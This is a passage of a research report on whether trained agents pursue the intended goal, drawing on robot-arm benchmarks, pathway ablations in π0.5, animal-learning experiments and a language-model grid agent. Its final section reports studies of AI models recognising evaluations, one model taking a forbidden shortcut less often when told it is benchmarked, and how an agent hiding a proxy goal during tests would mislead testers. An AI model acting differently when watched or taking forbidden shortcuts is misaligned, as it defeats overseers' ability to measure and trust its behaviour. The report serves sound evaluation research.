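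LIBERO-PRO has two position tests, which *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) describes in detail. The main one swaps the positions of an object required for the task and another object in the scene. The other, available only for the Object suite, moves the requested object by 7 to 35 cm along one axis of the table. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 on the second test. Its success rate fell from 100% in the original positions to 91% at 7 cm, about 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm and 11% at 28 cm, and it never succeeded at 35 cm.

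Some of the largest displacements are not a fair test of any model because the object starts beyond the arm's reach. This happens in five of the ten tasks when the object is moved 35 cm along one axis, but π0.5 also failed in the other five.

### Why are the scores on LIBERO-Plus so much higher?

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also rearranged the objects, yet the ten models it tested succeeded in 32% to 77% of episodes. π0, which failed completely in Zhou and colleagues' position test, scored 70%. The difference in how well models coped with a new layout may be due to the different designs of the two benchmarks' layout tests.

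Part of the LIBERO-Plus test leaves the requested object where it was and adds unfamiliar objects around it. A model that remembers the position can still succeed, and the added objects lowered success only slightly for five of the ten models. Success dropped much more when Fei and colleagues moved the requested object. A single layout score that combines both changes hides this larger drop, which is the result that matters most for a placement test.

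When LIBERO-Plus moves the object, it shifts and rotates it at random while keeping relations such as "next to the cookie box". LIBERO-PRO swaps two objects. In the Object suite, this moves the requested object by 18 to 38 cm and puts another graspable object in its old place. The results at different distances suggest a model can correct for a short shift but not a long one, so distance probably explains much of the gap.

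In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on both benchmarks. π0 succeeded in 76.9% of LIBERO-Plus layouts but only 0.2% of Object-suite swaps, so the choice of models does not explain the difference. Easy tasks do not explain it either, because Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of their models could solve, which lowered the scores slightly.

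### Where does the gripper close first?

Success rates do not show where the arm went. In one rearranged Goal task, π0.5's gripper closed first on the requested wine bottle in all 50 episodes, but the arm never put the bottle on top of the cabinet. On its own, the success rate of zero would suggest that the arm had not found the bottle.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded the first grasp, when the gripper command first changed from open to closed, and attributed it to the nearest object. They tested six models on five tasks from the Object suite. In one test they swapped the requested object with another, and in the other they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it.

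The second test was necessary because a model might return to the training place after a swap for either of two reasons. It might use the scene to identify its task, or it might associate the object's name in the instruction with a place. Both would lead it to the same spot. If the tester asks for a different object, a model relying on the scene should go to where the object in that scene's usual task normally stands, while a model relying on the instruction should go to where the newly requested object stood in its own training scenes. Zhang and colleagues used scenes in which the requested object itself stood in a third place.

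| Model | Episodes per test | After a swap: moved object / training place | After a new request: scene's usual spot / requested object's training place / requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 / 200 | 167 / 30 / 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 0 / 199 | 3 / 191 / 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 / 197 | 0 / 197 / 0 |
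| π0.5 | 200 | 42 / 121 | 36 / 157 / 2 |

After a swap, five of the six models went to the training place in 796 of 800 episodes and never to the requested object. When given new requests, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly ignored the instruction, while the three π models responded to it but went to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues call the first failure a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. Fei and colleagues found further evidence of the scene shortcut in OpenVLA-OFT, which did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one.

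A tester who changes the instruction has to make sure the model receives the new text. Singh and Kanjilal report that common test programs read the instruction from a file name that LIBERO-PRO had not changed, so models could be marked wrong for following the old instruction. In a re-evaluation they cite, π0.5's average success on changed tasks was 4% with the file-name text and 26% with the correct text.

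Only π0.5 reached the moved object, which it did in 42 of 200 episodes. In two of the five tasks, though, the swap put the requested object where the target object sits in other tasks, so the arm might have been repeating a movement learned for those tasks. Excluding those cases leaves 28 episodes. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for their next experiment and counted 29 with the same exclusions.

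The Object suite is a better test of whether robots follow a moved object than LIBERO-PRO as a whole. In the Spatial suite, all six models grasped the requested bowl first in 71% to 90% of episodes after a swap, although five of them almost never followed a moved object in the Object suite. The Spatial swaps probably often move something other than the bowl, such as the plate it should go on. When the bowl is still in its original place, grasping it first does not show whether the arm is following the bowl or going to that place.

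### Locating an object and still reaching elsewhere

A robot arm might return to the object's training position because the network cannot find the named object in the picture. Zhang and colleagues tested this by examining attention, the mechanism by which one part of the network's input draws on another. The network splits the instruction into short pieces of text and each picture into small patches. Attention weights determine how much information each piece of text draws from each patch.

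π0.5 seemed to locate the moved object, even though its arm usually went elsewhere. When the instruction named that object, the image patches showing it received 6.4 times as much attention from its name as an average patch did. When the instruction named a different object in the scene, the same patches received only 1.3 times the average. In the four other models measured, the figure for the object's own name was between 0.8 and 1.5.

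Attention weights do not show whether the network uses this information to move the arm, so the researchers blocked parts of the network, much as others had edited the maze-solving mouse's network.

In π0.5, the instruction can influence movement through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, information from the instruction passes into the image patches, and from there to the part of the network that generates movements. In the direct pathway, it passes straight from the instruction to that part. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway without changing the picture or the text, and counted first grasps in 200 episodes with swapped objects.

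| Pathways left open | First grasp on the moved object (stricter count) | First grasp at the training place |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29 | 119 |
| Direct only | 0 | 112 |
| Grounding only | 64 | 61 |
| Neither | 4 | 86 |

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated the reaches to the moved object, so the network had been using the object's position in the picture. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled those reaches and nearly halved the returns to the training place. Success at the whole task rose from 15 episodes to 81. (The 81 is more than 64 because the stricter count leaves out two of the five tasks.) With neither pathway blocked, the same instruction was therefore directing the arm towards both places, and the arm usually went to the old one.

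The two pathways had not conflicted in training, because both led to the object. With the direct pathway blocked, the arm still grasped the right object first in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes. In a separate run with the grounding pathway blocked, it grasped the right object first in 213 of 250 episodes.

To test what the direct pathway contributes, the researchers gave the movement generator the instruction for a second object during an orange juice task, while the image patches still received the juice instruction. The arm went to where the second object had been during training in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the generator received the juice instruction or no text.

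The scene, as well as the instruction, makes the arm return to the training place. With both pathways blocked, no information from the instruction could reach the movement generator, so the scene alone must account for the 86 of 200 episodes in which the arm still went there.

π0 behaved differently. Blocking either pathway never made it reach the moved object by the stricter count, which fits the weak attention from the object's name. Two models can therefore make the same mistake for different reasons, and their first grasps would not reveal it.

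### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues used this result to correct π0.5 without retraining it. The model generates a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten steps. At each step, the network outputs an adjustment v. The researchers also calculate the adjustment with each pathway blocked and subtract it from v. This gives v_g, the contribution of the grounding pathway, and v_d, the contribution of the direct one. The corrected adjustment is

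v + 5v_g − v_d

so the object's position in the picture counts for more, and the direct effect of the instruction is removed. For v_g, they block only the names of objects and only in the main camera's picture.

After swaps in the Object suite, the corrected model grasped the requested object first in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Compared episode by episode, the corrected model reached the requested object in 153 episodes where the uncorrected model had not, and there were no episodes where only the uncorrected model reached it. The researchers chose the factor of 5 partly using tasks that were also in the test, but the reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the ones used to choose it.

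Strengthening the whole instruction can make a robot reach for the moved object less often, because it also strengthens the direct pathway. With one existing method that does this, the robot reached for the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21. Most of the first grasps were of the butter, which stood where the soup had been during training.

The separate correction depends on the network being able to locate the object. It raised reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 of 50, but it did not help with barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right bottle. On π0, it produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes.

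Distance still mattered. In a separate test, the researchers moved three objects from the Goal suite and left their original training positions empty. The table shows how often the robot's first grasp was on the moved object.

| Model | Moved less than 20 cm | 20 to 30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0.5 with the correction | 100% | 100% | 50% |

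When the researchers replaced v_g with a push towards the object's true position, reaches beyond 30 cm rose from 50% to 81%. The arm could therefore have reached many of the objects that the corrected model missed.

### Moving the object during the episode

In all these tests, the object is in its new place before the arm starts to move. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-Displace, which moves the object during the episode. The object moves 2, 5 or 10 cm, either at once or gradually over 40 simulation steps. The move happens before the arm's first movement, halfway through its approach or just before the gripper closes.

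The researchers compared two vision-language-action models with their own system, SPARK. Unlike those models, SPARK uses a language model to write a plan that refers to objects by name, and a separate vision system to look up each object's position when the arm needs it. The table gives successes in 45 episodes with sudden jumps.

| System | No move | 2 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 39 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
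| π0.5 | 42 | 38 | 17 | 5 |
| SPARK without new position checks | 27 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| SPARK with new position checks | 36 | 19 | 23 | 12 |

Checking the position again helped at 5 and 10 cm. At 2 cm, the open gripper usually still fitted around the object, and stopping to look again hurt more than it helped. SPARK handled slides better, succeeding in 30 of 45 episodes at 10 cm. It also had advantages the other two models lacked, including depth measurements and a success-or-failure signal after each attempt.

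π0.5's low scores are not only due to surprise. When the object jumped 10 cm before the arm's first movement, which amounts to an ordinary placement test, the model succeeded in just 1 of 15 episodes. This is hard to reconcile with Singh and Kanjilal's results for the same kind of model, which succeeded in 91% of episodes at 7 cm and about 60% at 14 cm. Grant and colleagues used only three tasks and moved the objects in eight directions rather than along one axis at a time, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap. The comparisons within each study are safer than the absolute rates.

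Other recent benchmarks have also found that changes during an episode are difficult for models. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-MAX, which ran every episode with and without one such change. The changes lowered the success rates of fourteen models by 11 to 26 percentage points.

### Which 2026 systems do better?

The highest scores on LIBERO-PRO come from systems that write programs. According to Grant and colleagues, ASPIRE, which uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5, succeeds in 98.9% of episodes across the position and task changes in the Object, Goal and Spatial suites, after practising on other starting states of the same tasks. OpenRUA reaches 91.8% without practice but takes up to 240 minutes per episode. SPARK scores 74.4%, or 77.8% if it is told after each attempt whether it succeeded, and typically takes about 18 seconds.

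With these systems, a robot arm can complete most of the rearranged tasks. They are weaker evidence about what a network learns by copying demonstrations, because their programs can look up an object's location before reaching for it.

Singh and Kanjilal's RageVLA learns from demonstrations. They adapted LIBERO's recordings to new layouts, with objects and furniture at random positions and angles, and kept the 132,610 adapted recordings that still completed their task in simulation. The network also receives a list of the objects and their positions from a separate vision module. After swaps, the smaller version of RageVLA succeeded in 94% of Object episodes, compared with 17% for π0.5 on the public leaderboard. It also did better on Spatial (53% against 20%) and Long (51% against 8%), but not on Goal (36% against 38%). When the requested object moved 28 cm along one axis, RageVLA succeeded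 in 86.5% of episodes and π0.5 in 10.5%.

To check that the network was using the positions, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled them in the list and left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A model that had memorised its movements would have kept succeeding. The results come from one training seed, and the study does not separate the effect of the varied layouts from that of the object list.

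Chen and colleagues made smaller changes. They added demonstrations that kept the same instruction but mirrored or shifted the scene, which changed the correct movement. They also trained π0.5 on each original demonstration together with its altered version. Average success after swaps rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, success at positions not seen in training rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations.

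Varying the layout helps only if the network can distinguish the layouts from the picture. The researchers' first attempt, in the Object suite, mirrored the scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the picture. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

### A wrong goal, a replayed movement or weak perception?

An arm that returns to the training place might be replaying a memorised movement, or it might be using its cameras to head for that place. Weak perception could explain why the arm does not go to the object, but not what guides it instead.

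Moving an object a short distance is a simple test for replay, because a robot that exactly repeated a trained movement would reach for the old position. Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 adjusted its reach when the object was moved 10 cm. They then swapped the requested object with another and also shifted the other object, which was now near the requested object's position in training. In all nine trials, the arm followed the shifted object instead of the requested one. It was using vision to adjust its movement, but was reaching for the wrong object.

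The same study classified what π0.5 did in 381 trials with changed scenes or instructions. In 69% it carried out a familiar task or a mixture of familiar tasks, in 27% it did roughly what the new situation required, and in 4% it moved incoherently. People assigned these labels, and a second person who checked 117 of the trials mostly agreed about which ones showed familiar behaviour. The percentages depend on the researchers' choice of changes, but they suggest that incoherent movement is not the usual problem.

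Changing the arm's starting pose could also test for replay, because an arm that repeated a memorised movement would miss the object. Fei and colleagues found that this change reduced π0's success from 94% to 7% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97% to 37%. This is consistent with replay, but they recorded only success, so the arms may have failed for other reasons. Recording the arm's first grasp with the object left in its training place would be more informative.

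A tester can leave the place empty to find out whether the arm is reaching for the place or for the object now there. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm closed on air, so it did not need an object there to reach.

Testing for weak perception requires more than checking that the object is visible. In some of the maze experiments, shrinking the picture erased the object. Here, the vision-language model from which the π models were built directs attention to the moved object in the same kind of picture, so the information is available. The robot model must still connect the name with the object and use that connection to move, and blocking the pathways showed that π0.5 does so at least some of the time.

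This is also the best evidence that π0.5 has learned a wrong goal. Zhang and colleagues' correction made π0.5 fetch many of the moved objects without further training, so it already had the skills that Shah and colleagues' definition requires. Without the correction, it usually made a controlled reach to the place associated with the object's name. This proxy goal can reasonably be described as "go to where this object usually stands", though the scene also influences the reach and the cameras still guide the final approach.

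The case is weaker for π0. It returned to the object's training position even more consistently, but neither blocking a pathway nor applying the correction revealed an ability to find objects that had moved far. It may therefore have returned because it lacked the capability to find them.

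## Does following an object show that the agent values it?

Suppose a simulated mouse goes straight to the cheese in every distinguishing level, wherever the testers put it. Its behaviour is then directed at the cheese, and so far this report has used "values" to mean only that. Whether the mouse can value the cheese in any further sense depends on what a goal is, which philosophers disagree about.

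### Three accounts of a goal

Daniel Dennett argues in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it reliably predicts its behaviour. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then assumes that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and wants. If the predictions keep coming true, Dennett sees no deeper fact about whether the system "really" has the goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

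On this view, a randomised-placement test is direct evidence about goals, because the hypotheses that a mouse wants the cheese and that it wants the corner predict different routes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a mouse counts as directed at cheese to the extent that its moves can be predicted by assuming it is optimising for cheese. The score is lowest for a mouse that moves at random and highest for one that always makes the single best move.

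On a representational view, a goal is a state inside the system that stands for an outcome and helps to bring it about, so predicting an agent's behaviour well is not enough to show that it has a goal. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagines a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a table. A similar table could list the right move for every possible maze and would pass any placement test, though it would contain only moves and no representation of an outcome. On this view, a placement test can only give researchers a reason to look inside the agent, as they did when they edited channel 55 in the maze-solving mouse.

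On a deflationary view, the agent has only habits tied to cues. The network receives a picture with a yellow patch on the left and outputs "left" because that move earned reward when similar pictures came up in training. A trained policy does work this way, since the reward is not among its inputs. Dennett's defenders can reply that a person's behaviour can also be completely described in terms of nerve cells, and that this doesn't make it false that the person wants lunch. The disagreement matters in practice only if there are situations where a habit and a goal would lead to different behaviour. Psychologists have looked for such situations in rats since the 1940s.

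### Rats in a cross-shaped maze

A rat that reliably finds food in a maze may have learned to turn right, or it may have learned where the food is. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning*, compared how easily rats learn each of these. Their maze was a cross with two opposite starting points and food at one of the other two ends. Eight rats always found the food by making the same turn, so its location changed with their starting point. For another eight, the food stayed in one place, so the correct turn changed instead.

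All eight rats in the fixed-place group learned the task within 8 trials and then made ten runs without an error. No rat in the fixed-turn group learned as quickly, and five had still not made ten correct runs in a row after 72 trials. Tolman took this as evidence against the theory that rats learn only chains of movements. Other laboratories got different results, and Restle (1957), reviewing the dispute in *Discrimination of Cues in Mazes*, concluded that neither kind of learning is generally stronger. Rats use whichever cues are available, so a room full of visible landmarks favours learning the place.

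Tolman and colleagues measured how easily rats learn a rule that the experimenters have chosen. The equivalent of a placement test moves the rat's starting point instead of the object. Experimenters train rats to run from one start to food in one location, then start them from the opposite arm. A rat that has learned where the food is still goes there, while one that has learned which way to turn ends up in the arm opposite the food.

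In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place and Response Learning*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) ran the test on the same rats after 7 days of training and again after 14. Before each test, they injected some rats with lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences part of the brain, and the others with salt water.

| Region silenced | Test after 7 days of training | Test after 14 days of training |
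|---|---|---|
| None | Went to the place | Made the turn |
| Hippocampus | No clear preference | Made the turn |
| Caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

The food had not moved between the two tests and the reward was the same, yet the untreated rats switched from going to the same place to making the same turn. A tester who ran only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other stage of training. The same could be true of artificial agents, so testers should repeat a placement test on copies of the network saved at different stages. Longer training can move an agent towards the intended goal rather than towards habit, as it did with the mice in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish game.

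Even after 14 days, the rats went back to the place when their caudate nucleus was silenced, so they still knew where it was. Their usual behaviour showed only which of two kinds of learning was controlling it. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues blocked one of π0.5's pathways, it reached for moved objects more than twice as often.

### Does the animal still want the food?

A rat that finds its way to the right place may still be doing so out of habit. To test whether an animal acts because it wants what the action produces, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, made the food unattractive after the animal had learned to work for it:

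1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also received another kind of pellet whatever they did.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers gave the rats an aversion to one of the two foods by making them ill after they had eaten it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food.
3. The rats could then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced any food.

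Rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing produced unpleasant food, because pressing produced nothing. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is now unpleasant. A pure habit of pressing whenever the lever is there contains no information about which food used to follow, so it should have been equally strong in both groups.

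More training changed the result here too. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) reported that devaluation reduced pressing in rats trained with 100 rewarded presses but not in rats trained with 500.

*The Intentionality of Animal Action* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1990) bases its definition of purposeful action on experiments of this kind. An action is purposeful if it depends on a belief that it causes the outcome and on a current desire for the outcome. This definition makes the representational view testable through behaviour, since only an animal with some internal record of the outcome could adjust its actions when that belief or desire changes.

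### What moving the object leaves untested

Moving an object shows what the agent uses to pick out its target, but not whether the agent would stop pursuing the target if it lost its value. The table gives the predictions for four kinds of agent.

| What guides the agent | Object moved | Agent starts from the opposite side | Object loses its worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of making one turn | Makes the old turn | Makes the old turn and misses the object | No change |
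| A habit of going to one place | Goes to the old place | Reaches the object | No change |
| A habit of approaching the object on sight | Goes to the object | Reaches the object | No change |
| The object's present worth | Goes to the object | Reaches the object | Stops pursuing it |

The last two agents behave identically until the object loses its worth. No number of new positions would separate them.

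A standard CoinRun agent would fail a devaluation test simply because it cannot detect that the coin's value has changed. Its network does not change after training, and its observations do not include the coin's current value. A fair test must convey the new value to the agent without letting it practise the full task.

For a simulated mouse, such a test might use two doors, with cheese always behind the blue one and olives always behind the green one. After the mouse has learned to use both, the researchers train it a little more in a small room without doors, where eating cheese now loses the mouse a point. They then stop all learning and put the mouse back in front of the closed doors. A mouse that avoids the blue door has connected the door with the cheese and the cheese with its new value. The food has to be out of sight, because a mouse that steered away from visible cheese might only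 have learned a new habit in the small room. The researchers should devalue the olives instead for a second group of mice, in case the extra training disrupts behaviour in general. An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment could pass this test, but a policy that only maps pictures to moves probably would not, even if it followed moved cheese perfectly.

### A language model and a useless key

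Testers can tell a language-model agent about a new goal more easily, because they can write it in the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model receives the whole grid as text, with instructions to reach the goal square, and chooses one move at a time. The researchers generated 300 random grids and ran the model ten times in each. They then rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance.

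This is reassuring, but the comparison could miss a preference for one part of the grid. Suppose the model tends to drift towards the bottom right. If the original goals are spread evenly over the grid, rotating the grids will make the task easier in some cases and harder in others, and the average will hardly change. Grouping the results by the goal's position, as with the maze-solving mouse, would be a more sensitive test.

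The researchers also tested whether other objects would distract the model. In one version, a key opened a door that blocked the way, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Overall, 97.2% of moves were optimal and 75% of the rest went towards the key, so mistakes in that direction made up only about 2% of all moves.

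Both figures need a chance baseline, because collecting a key on a shortest route to the goal takes no extra moves, and some wrong moves would go towards the key's square even if it were empty. A third version of the task deals with this better. Two equally short routes led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers also ran the model in matching grids without the key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference between the routes. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

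The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt does not always override this association. Alternatively, because the prompt explains what keys and doors are, a model that has misread the grid might collect a key in case there is a door.

The prompt in these experiments names the goal, so, unlike in CoinRun, moving the goal cannot show which of two goals the reward instilled. The test can still measure how fully the stated goal controls the model's behaviour when something else competes with it. The useless key helps measure this, while the rotated grids mainly test whether the model can find its way. A tester could get closer to the original question by leaving the goal ambiguous, for example by showing the model solved grids in which a star always lies in the top right corner and asking it to continue in the same way.

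A wrong move may also come from a wrong belief. The researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations, then worked out the best move in the reconstructed grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstruction. They conclude that many errors come from an imprecise internal map rather than from the lack of a goal.

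That conclusion also needs a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to a goal that lies diagonally from it, so a fair share of errors would look correct even on an unrelated map. Overall, the model's moves also matched the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The reconstruction accounted for more of the moves when the researchers considered several likely positions for the model and the goal instead of one for each, but any move is more likely to fit when more positions are allowed.

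### Making the agent pay

Another way to look for something stronger than a habit is to make one object harder to reach. The tester offers two objects, places one where the agent has to take a detour to reach it, and varies the detour's length. An agent that gives up something else to reach an object must care about it to some extent, and one that makes no detour for it presumably doesn't.

The length at which the agent changes its mind gives a rough price. If each step reduces a reward by a factor γ, and the agent is indifferent between a near object and a far one that takes k extra steps, then

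value of near object = γᵏ × value of far object

Langosco's team used a discount of 0.999 in CoinRun. At that discount, an agent that switches to the near object once the far one is 20 steps further away values the near object 98% as much as the far one. An agent that valued the far object twice as highly should accept a detour of 693 steps, which is longer than any direct route in a 25 by 25 maze. Testers can therefore use detours to compare only objects of nearly equal value, unless training penalises each step more heavily.

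This calculation suggests that real agents do not trade off distance in this way. The maze-solving mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese in one maze and refused to go two squares in another, though at a discount factor of 0.999 per step, such detours reduce the reward by less than half a percent. A simpler explanation is that the mouse responds more weakly to cheese in some positions. An agent whose response to an object fades with distance will refuse long detours without making any trade-off. But straight-line distance can't fully explain the mouse's behaviour, because it also became less likely to go for the cheese when Mini and colleagues lengthened the path and left the straight-line distance unchanged.

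An animal's willingness to work for a reward can also change when its preference does not. Salamone, Cousins and Bucher (1994) gave rats a choice between two arms of a maze, one with more food than the other, and sometimes put a barrier in front of the larger amount. Rats with reduced dopamine in part of the brain tended to settle for the smaller amount when they had to climb the barrier to get the larger one, but they still preferred the larger one when there was no barrier. Someone who saw only the trials with the barrier might have concluded that these rats no longer cared how much food they got.

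A single detour may also be an accident, so this test needs an invisible-object baseline, just as CoinRun does.

Even a clear finding that the agent takes detours to reach the object wouldn't rule out the deflationary view that it is acting from habit. A strong habit can persist even when it harms the agent, as when a moth flies into a flame. Detours would be more informative in combination with devaluation. If a mouse stopped making them once the cheese had lost its worth, habit couldn't explain the change.

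### One record of behaviour, two models of the world

Bellot and colleagues prove that some uncertainty remains however carefully an observer watches an agent. They assume that the agent does whatever its model of the world predicts will work best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment. Two such agents can have the same goal, match in everything an observer has seen and still choose differently in a new situation.

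Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. Two types have good blood pressure; A works for one of them and B for both. The other three have poor blood pressure; A works for one of these and B for a different one. Overall, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%.

Now suppose that all patients start taking a second drug, which gives them good blood pressure. Nothing changes for the two types that already had it. What happens to the other three depends on facts that never came up in training, and the system's model could contain either of these answers:

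| | A works for | B works for | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% of patients | 80% | B |
| Second model | 80% of patients | 40% | A |

Both models predict the same results for patients who don't take the second drug, so an observer can't tell from the training data which one the system has learned.

Without any observations, the system's estimate of B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −1 to +1. Data from the patients who had good blood pressure all along narrow the range to between −0.4 and +0.8. The more often the new condition occurred in training, the narrower the range becomes. If it never occurred, as with a coin that was always at the right-hand end, behaviour in training rules out no value between −1 and +1.

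These limits apply to predictions about untested situations. A placement test avoids them for the placements it includes, because the tester observes the behaviour instead of inferring it. Amin and Singh's method of redesigning the environment has the same advantage, but it assumes that the agent always acts optimally for a single fixed reward, which the maze-solving mouse does not seem to do.

The medical example also shows that different behaviour need not mean different goals. An agent that runs past a coin might want coins but wrongly expect to find them only at the end of the level. This explanation is most plausible when the coin is off the screen. Testers can make it less likely by counting only levels where the coin came into view while the agent could still reach it.

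### Is there a fact about what the mouse wants?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Several of their arguments use variations on the mouse and the cheese.

In one case, a mouse is in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero when a system cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in the maze without cheese. They also object that whether the mouse "affects" the outcome in the black-hole case depends on how one describes the situation.

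For a tester, these cases are a reason to choose levels in which it matters where the mouse goes, rather than to give up.

An agent may also perform poorly because it lacks ability rather than interest. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a response to this problem by Everitt and colleagues (2025), who first measure what an agent can do in simple, controlled tasks and then calculate how well it could do on the whole task with those abilities. If the agent actually does much worse, it is not fully using its abilities for the task.

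The problem of granularity is harder to solve. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any piece? Would it still come if it could only eat the cheese later? Would cream cheese do? Each question suggests another experiment, like the tests with coloured lines and gems. But there are endless questions of this kind, and the agent's training would not have settled the answers to many of them. Looking inside the network does not avoid the difficulty. Xu and Rivera train classifiers to recognise goal-directed networks from their activations, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this method faces the same problem of telling one goal from a slightly more specific one.

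This is a good argument against claims that make no comparison, such as "the mouse wants cheese". It is much weaker against comparisons. "The mouse goes to the cheese rather than to the corner when the two are on different branches" is either true or false for a given set of mazes, whatever one calls the behaviour. Dennett makes a similar point about goals in *Real Patterns* (1991). People can choose how to describe a system, but the system's behaviour determines whether the description predicts well.

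### When the agent recognises the test

A placement test is informative only if the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. This is a reasonable assumption for a CoinRun agent, since its training never rewarded it for telling tests from ordinary levels. But language-model agents have been trained on text about experiments on AI systems, and they may infer from an object in an odd place that they are being tested.

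In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release tests of new models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, in 96% of runs of one test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

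In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs inside the network that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that this figure doesn't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

Telling a model that it is being tested has had mixed effects in experiments. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The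 models also did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, so recognising a test does not always make a model look better than it is.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from a single sentence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one environment. It may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's findings, because the added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures.

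If a model can disguise its goal, a success is weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose, with the same invented rates as for the mouse at the junction, that an agent pursuing the coin goes to it in 90% of levels and an agent pursuing the end of the level does so in 10%. Each run then favours one goal over the other by 9 to 1. If the second agent recognises half of the tests and imitates the first agent in those, it goes to the coin in 50% of levels. A run to the coin now favours the intended goal by only 1.8 to 1, while a run past the coin still favours the proxy by 5 to 1. If the second agent recognised every test, it would go to the coin as often as the first, and no number of successes could distinguish them.

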